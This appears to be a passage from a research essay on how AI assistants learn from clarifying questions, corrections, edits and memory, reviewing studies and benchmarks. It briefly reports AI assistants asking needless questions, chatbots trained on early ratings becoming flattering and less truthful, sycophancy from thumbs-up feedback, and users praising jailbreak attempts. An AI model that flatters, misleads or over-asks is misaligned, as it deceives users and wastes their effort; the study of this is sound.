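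In the same study, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. This criterion is broader than the one in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, because a request can be ambiguous even when every reading of it calls for the same action. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

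### Why usage counts can't rank the channels

Claude asks questions more often than users correct it, but this doesn't show that its questions work better, because the count includes needless questions as well as useful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before it acts, may affect how often it asks.

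Interruptions are an equally poor measure of correction. Users made 17% of them because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and another 14% because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The count also leaves out mistakes that users never noticed.

Clarification and correction also affect each other's counts, because a question that prevents a mistake removes the need for a correction. Suppose two assistants have identical usage counts, with 20 questions and 5 corrections each over 100 tasks. The first assistant's questions all prevented mistakes, and its user corrected the only 5 it made. The second assistant asked 15 needless questions and made 20 mistakes, of which its user noticed 5.

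A change over time in how often people intervene can mean different things. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, however, interruptions rose with experience. More experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they supervised it in the same way.

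A developer could test whether clarifying questions help by randomly switching them off in some low-risk sessions and comparing the finished work, including mistakes that users missed, and the time users spent on it. A similar trial could test whether learning from corrections helps by having the assistant fix the current task but store nothing from the user's corrections.

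## How much can an assistant learn from feedback after it has acted?

Counting interruptions doesn't show what an assistant learns from them. Suppose Kate no longer likes tea and the assistant brings it anyway. It will bring tea again unless Kate notices the mistake and says something, the assistant understands what she meant, and its new note reaches the model the next time she asks.

PAHF's proof assumes that they all succeed after the first error. To see what happens otherwise, let p be the chance that an error leads to a correction that works, and treat each error as an independent chance. The average number of errors after a switch is then

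p + 2(1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

The table applies this to Kate's 1,000 requests and five switches. It also compares waiting for corrections with the earlier schedule of check-ins. Asking "Still tea?" every n requests takes 1,000/n questions and leaves about 5(n − 1)/2 errors if Kate makes no corrections. We calculated all of these figures ourselves.

| Chance that a correction works (p) | Errors per switch | Errors from five switches | Check-ins are cheaper if an error is worse than |
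|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 200 questions |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 67 questions |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 3.6 questions |

If Kate finds a wrong drink four times as annoying as a question, and only one error in ten leads to a correction that works, check-ins make sense even for drinks.

The value of p can be low even if no single step is very unreliable. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, p is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and a switch causes 2.4 errors on average. If each step succeeds half the time, a switch causes an average of 16 errors.

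The independence assumption is also optimistic. Kate sees every drink, but if the assistant files her receipts in the wrong folder and she never opens it, she won't notice the tenth mistake any more than the first. Suppose half of her switches concern things she always corrects and half concern things she never checks. With 200 requests between switches, the assistant makes an average of about 100 errors per switch instead of two.

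### How often people object

In chat, people often respond to unsatisfactory answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with GPT models. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

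They define feedback broadly, to include telling the model it is wrong, with or without saying how to fix the problem, rephrasing a request, and asking for something the answer left out. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as feedback even if the user never mentioned labels before.

These figures can't be used to estimate p. All 34 users sent at least two messages, so the sample excludes anyone who left after a wrong first answer. The study also counted messages that contained feedback, whereas p depends on how many mistakes received none. Finally, objecting in a chat takes only one more line of typing, much less work than checking a long delegated task.

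According to Li and colleagues, users rarely say how they want an assistant to treat them and mostly reveal it through reactions scattered across unrelated sessions.

### What a remark means

An assistant can't learn from a correction it doesn't recognize. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in their fully labelled conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. If Kate corrected every wrong drink but her assistant recognized only 36% of her corrections, each switch would still cause nearly three errors. A current model would probably do better, since GPT-4o-mini was already a small model in 2025.

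The assistant also has to work out how widely a remark applies. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That remark belongs in this user's preference memory, not in the training of a shared model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real negative feedback by how widely it should apply, and the model classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to anyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

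Researchers disagree about how much real feedback helps. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. They compared the two versions with a reward model, which scores the quality of responses. Even when the reward model's input included the complaint, the version written with the complaint scored higher only 48% of the time.

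They also trained small models on the rewritten answers. Using the complaints improved scores on a benchmark of short questions in three of four cases, compared with training on rewritten answers from randomly chosen conversations. But it lowered scores in all four cases on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions. They suggest the WildBench scores may be lower because training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

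Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback was useful but the scoring did not show it. They tested directly whether a revision fixed the problem. In one set of tests, they planted errors in good answers, such as changing a command that deleted a database's inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. In another, they used real complaints, keeping only those that would apply to any user. A model revised each answer with and without the feedback.

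| Test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged which revision was better for the real complaints that a model had resolved only when it saw the feedback. It chose the successful revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than chance, but a developer who relied on such a judge could easily conclude that the feedback had not helped.

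The same weakness limits how well an assistant can check its own work. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the right one 72% of the time if the planted error was one Gemini had needed feedback to fix, compared with 88% if Gemini could fix the error alone. A model that overlooks a mistake may also fail to recognize the repair, so the user's remark can contain information that the model would not get from a second look.

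The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. On planted errors, the automatic check of whether a revision had worked agreed closely with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. The real complaints also exclude personal preferences. Feedback should matter more for these, because a model can't infer from a request for pasta that the user is vegan.

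### Learning from edits

An assistant can learn from a user's edits even when the user doesn't explain them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which the assistant drafts an email or a summary and the user revises it. A language model then writes a short description of a preference that would explain the changes, and the assistant looks up descriptions from similar past situations before it writes the next draft. Gao and colleagues measured the user's effort by edit distance, the amount of text someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Their method needed less editing than the alternatives they tested, although a language model played the user.

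Edits are a more reliable source of feedback than comments, because a user who wants a different email has to change it anyway. They show exactly what the user wanted, but not why. Suppose Kate edits an email to her sister, deleting "I hope this finds you well" and changing "Kind regards" to "Love". She may dislike the opening in every email, while the new ending probably applies only to her sister. If the assistant records both changes as general preferences, it will end her emails to the bank with "Love".

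An unedited draft is weaker evidence, because Kate may have liked it or may have been in a hurry. The method also needs something the user can edit, and users can't edit a delivered drink or a completed payment. Similarly, Liu and colleagues say that most methods that learn from interactions after release apply only to a limited range of tasks.

### Preferences that appear when a person sees an option

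Corrections can also reveal wishes that the user didn't have before the assistant acted. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that shop and book travel, calls these triggered preferences. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes wouldn't mention them when asked what kind of shoes they want, but might want them after the agent points out a pair that has them.

The benchmark has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, and a language model plays the user in each. The user reveals a triggered preference only when the agent mentions the feature it concerns, and the user deflects general questions such as "Is there anything else you want?" The user can also have firm requirements that the first message leaves out, flexible wishes, and wishes that nothing available can satisfy. In the last case, the agent has to report the problem before the user will name an acceptable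 alternative.

Each preference gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the outcome satisfies it. The table gives the average scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, and GPT-5.1 on the tasks they completed with a standard prompt.

| Preference | Shopping, Claude | Shopping, GPT-5.1 | Travel, Claude | Travel, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
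| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Unavailable | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

In shopping, triggered preferences were by far the hardest for every model, with average scores between 0.09 and 0.30 across models and prompts. In travel, Claude did slightly worse on unavailable preferences, so the results don't support the paper's claim that triggered preferences were the hardest type in both settings. The difference may be due to the number of options. The shop has 1.2 million products, while a traveller has about 14 options for each booking, so an assistant booking travel is more likely to mention the right feature, or to book the right option by luck.

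The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent state before every step whether it had any unresolved doubt about the user's preferences. This hardly changed overall results for the GPT and Claude models. GPT-5.1's score on triggered shopping preferences rose from 0.18 to 0.30, but the shopping test has only about 35 such preferences, so the gain amounts to about four of them. A prompt about doubts also seems unlikely to help much here, because the agent has to consider a preference that nobody has yet.

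The benchmark can't be used to estimate how common triggered preferences are, because its designers wrote them in and made the simulated user withhold them when asked directly. It also ends when the agent buys something, so it measures reactions to proposals rather than corrections after an action. But the runner's reaction to a proposal could reveal the same wish as a later correction. Looking at three pairs of shoes before the purchase takes a minute, but a runner who discovers the plates after the shoes arrive has to return them.

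### Recovering in the same conversation

Even when an assistant understands a correction, it may not fully abandon its mistake. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models did much worse when they received a request in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. They tended to fill the gaps with early assumptions, produce a full answer too soon and then rely on that answer even after later messages contradicted it.

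The conversations Liu and colleagues studied show a similar difficulty. In one collection, where most answers came from Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, the model's next answer after a user complained scored better than its first only 58% of the time. In WildChat, where the answers came from GPT models, the figure was 74%. The reward model's input included the complaint, so a worthwhile correction should have scored higher.

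Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of real complaints, so newer models seem better at repairing a single answer. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave it the request, the faulty answer and the feedback in a fresh prompt, which is easier than recovering at the end of a long conversation full of the model's own earlier assumptions. Developers could therefore test software that responds to a serious correction by restating the request with the correction included and starting the task again. This wouldn't undo actions the assistant had already taken, such as sending an email based on the wrong assumption.

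### Remembering a correction

A correction can help with the next task only if it stays in memory and is given to the model when relevant. Li and colleagues tested this with users' preferences for the assistant's behaviour, such as how much to explain or when to act without approval. Each of four simulated users had 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months and expressed these preferences only by reacting to what it did. In the final tests, the assistant had to pick the right setting for each preference.

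Without memory, the assistants were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Accuracy rose to 59.2% when the model read a memory file in full. Three systems that searched a store for relevant entries, as PAHF does, scored about 50%, so months of reactions had barely improved their accuracy.

The main problem was the search. In a sample of tests, the three search-based systems gave the model an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the file did so in 60 of 111. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder the assistant sent without being asked. All the systems had stored the objection, but the search-based ones didn't retrieve it when the assistant next had to decide whether to contact the user unprompted. One of them retrieved the old reminder but not the objection.

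This is a natural result of searching by similarity. A request to book a train resembles earlier requests about trains more than it resembles "don't message me unless I ask". PAHF's users had preferences about drinks and televisions. A request for a drink or a television is likely to match those preferences, so PAHF's results may provide little evidence about corrections to an assistant's manner.

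Giving a model the right preference doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. When Li and colleagues told models exactly which setting the user wanted, the models selected it almost every time. Yet for five of the settings, including very short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies followed the setting well, compared with 95% for the others. One model selected the hidden-reasoning setting and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. A correction of this sort has to overcome a habit from training, and a note may not be enough.

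### Old notes, withdrawn notes and notes used too widely

After a user's preference changes, an assistant may retrieve both the old note and the new one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants follow the current preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on an outdated preference in 16% of cases when it had the whole conversation in view. When it used a common memory system instead, the rate rose to 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

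In tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 53% when Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, but 26% when it retrieved both the old and updated versions, which happened in about two thirds of cases. LightMem usually retrieved only the old version. Storing a correction without removing or marking the preference it replaces may therefore improve the assistant's answers only slightly.

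In these tests, three of the memory systems made over 60% of their errors after retrieving the relevant information, whereas Li and colleagues found that search was the bottleneck. The difference probably reflects the kind of preference being tested. A question about laptops easily brings up notes about laptops, which the model then has to choose among, but it doesn't bring up a remark about unwanted reminders.

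A small test that Lu and colleagues ran on their own memory system suggests that labelling each note's status helps when a user replaces a preference but not when the user retracts one. The system labelled nearly all replaced and retracted preferences correctly. Models that read the labelled notes answered 9 out of 10 questions correctly for replaced preferences, but only 1 or 2 out of 10 for retracted ones. The one model tested with unlabelled notes answered 8 out of 10 correctly for replaced preferences and none for retracted ones.

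Ten questions per case is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the gap is hard to dismiss. The failures may occur partly because a note saying "do not mention her love of modernist architecture" still puts the words "modernist architecture" in the model's input. A developer could have the software withhold retracted notes instead of relying on the model to ignore them. But Lu and colleagues argue that if the notes were removed altogether, the assistant would no longer recognize the withdrawn preference when it came up in other words.

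Assistants can also apply a valid note where it doesn't belong. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user who likes concise writing asks for a team report with detailed requirements, which the assistant should follow despite the preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79% of such tasks right with the full conversation and 28% with Mem0's short notes. But the share of answers that wrongly followed the user's preference rose only from 17% to 21%, so over-applied notes explain little of the drop. Perhaps the notes had lost other details that the tasks required.

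Telling a model to be more careful with its notes involves a trade-off. An instruction to use memory only when appropriate made DeepSeek much better at setting a preference aside when verified evidence contradicted it, at least when it could see the full conversation. But the instruction also made it 13 to 21 points worse at tasks where it should have used the preference.

Xiang and colleagues also tried asking "Are you sure?" after each answer, and average performance fell by 10 to 28 points. They conclude that the challenge reinforces answers based on memory, but this fits poorly with the especially large drop, 22 to 46 points, on tasks where the right answer did depend on memory. The model may instead have treated the question as a sign that it was wrong and abandoned good answers. Kate would do better to say what she wants than to express doubt. If she expresses only doubt, the assistant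 might ask what is wrong before it changes anything.

### Approval that comes too soon

Besides failing to object, a user can approve of something that turns out badly. Kate might thank the assistant for finding a cheap flight, then discover at the airport that the fare doesn't include her suitcase. An assistant that treats praise or silence as evidence that it chose well would become more confident in a bad choice.

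Discovering mistakes late also adds errors, even if Kate then corrects every one. If the consequences of a choice become visible only after d more requests of the same kind, the assistant repeats the mistake on each of those requests, and the average number of errors per switch rises from 1/p to about 1/p + d. If d is 10 and Kate corrects every error she sees, five switches cause 55 errors instead of five.

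Praise in real conversations can also mislead because some users praise a model for complying when it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that, for this reason, the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In one of their two collections, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. When they trained models to favour the kind of answer that drew praise and avoid the kind that drew complaints, the results were mixed, and one model got worse at WildBench. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings and sycophancy suggests the same problem can occur on a larger scale.

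*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests how the timing of feedback affects chatbots that advise people on decisions such as what to buy. If raters score the advice before anyone knows how the purchase turned out, a chatbot can earn a high score by making the product sound right. Training on those scores made chatbots more pleasing and less truthful, and their customers made worse purchases. The paper proposes simulating what happens next and showing the rater the outcome before asking for a score. A customer who learns that their new television lacks a feature they wanted will rate the chatbot's confident advice differently. Chatbots trained on these later ratings gave more useful advice, including in tests with people.

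The method depends on a simulation that includes the consequences that matter. It is fairly easy to simulate a customer finding out that a television lacks a feature, but much harder to simulate how a career decision will look in five years. The method also changes how a developer trains the shared model, not what the assistant stores about Kate. Her own assistant could do something simpler and ask for her verdict later, such as after the flight instead of after the booking. That takes another question, but by then she knows how the booking turned out.
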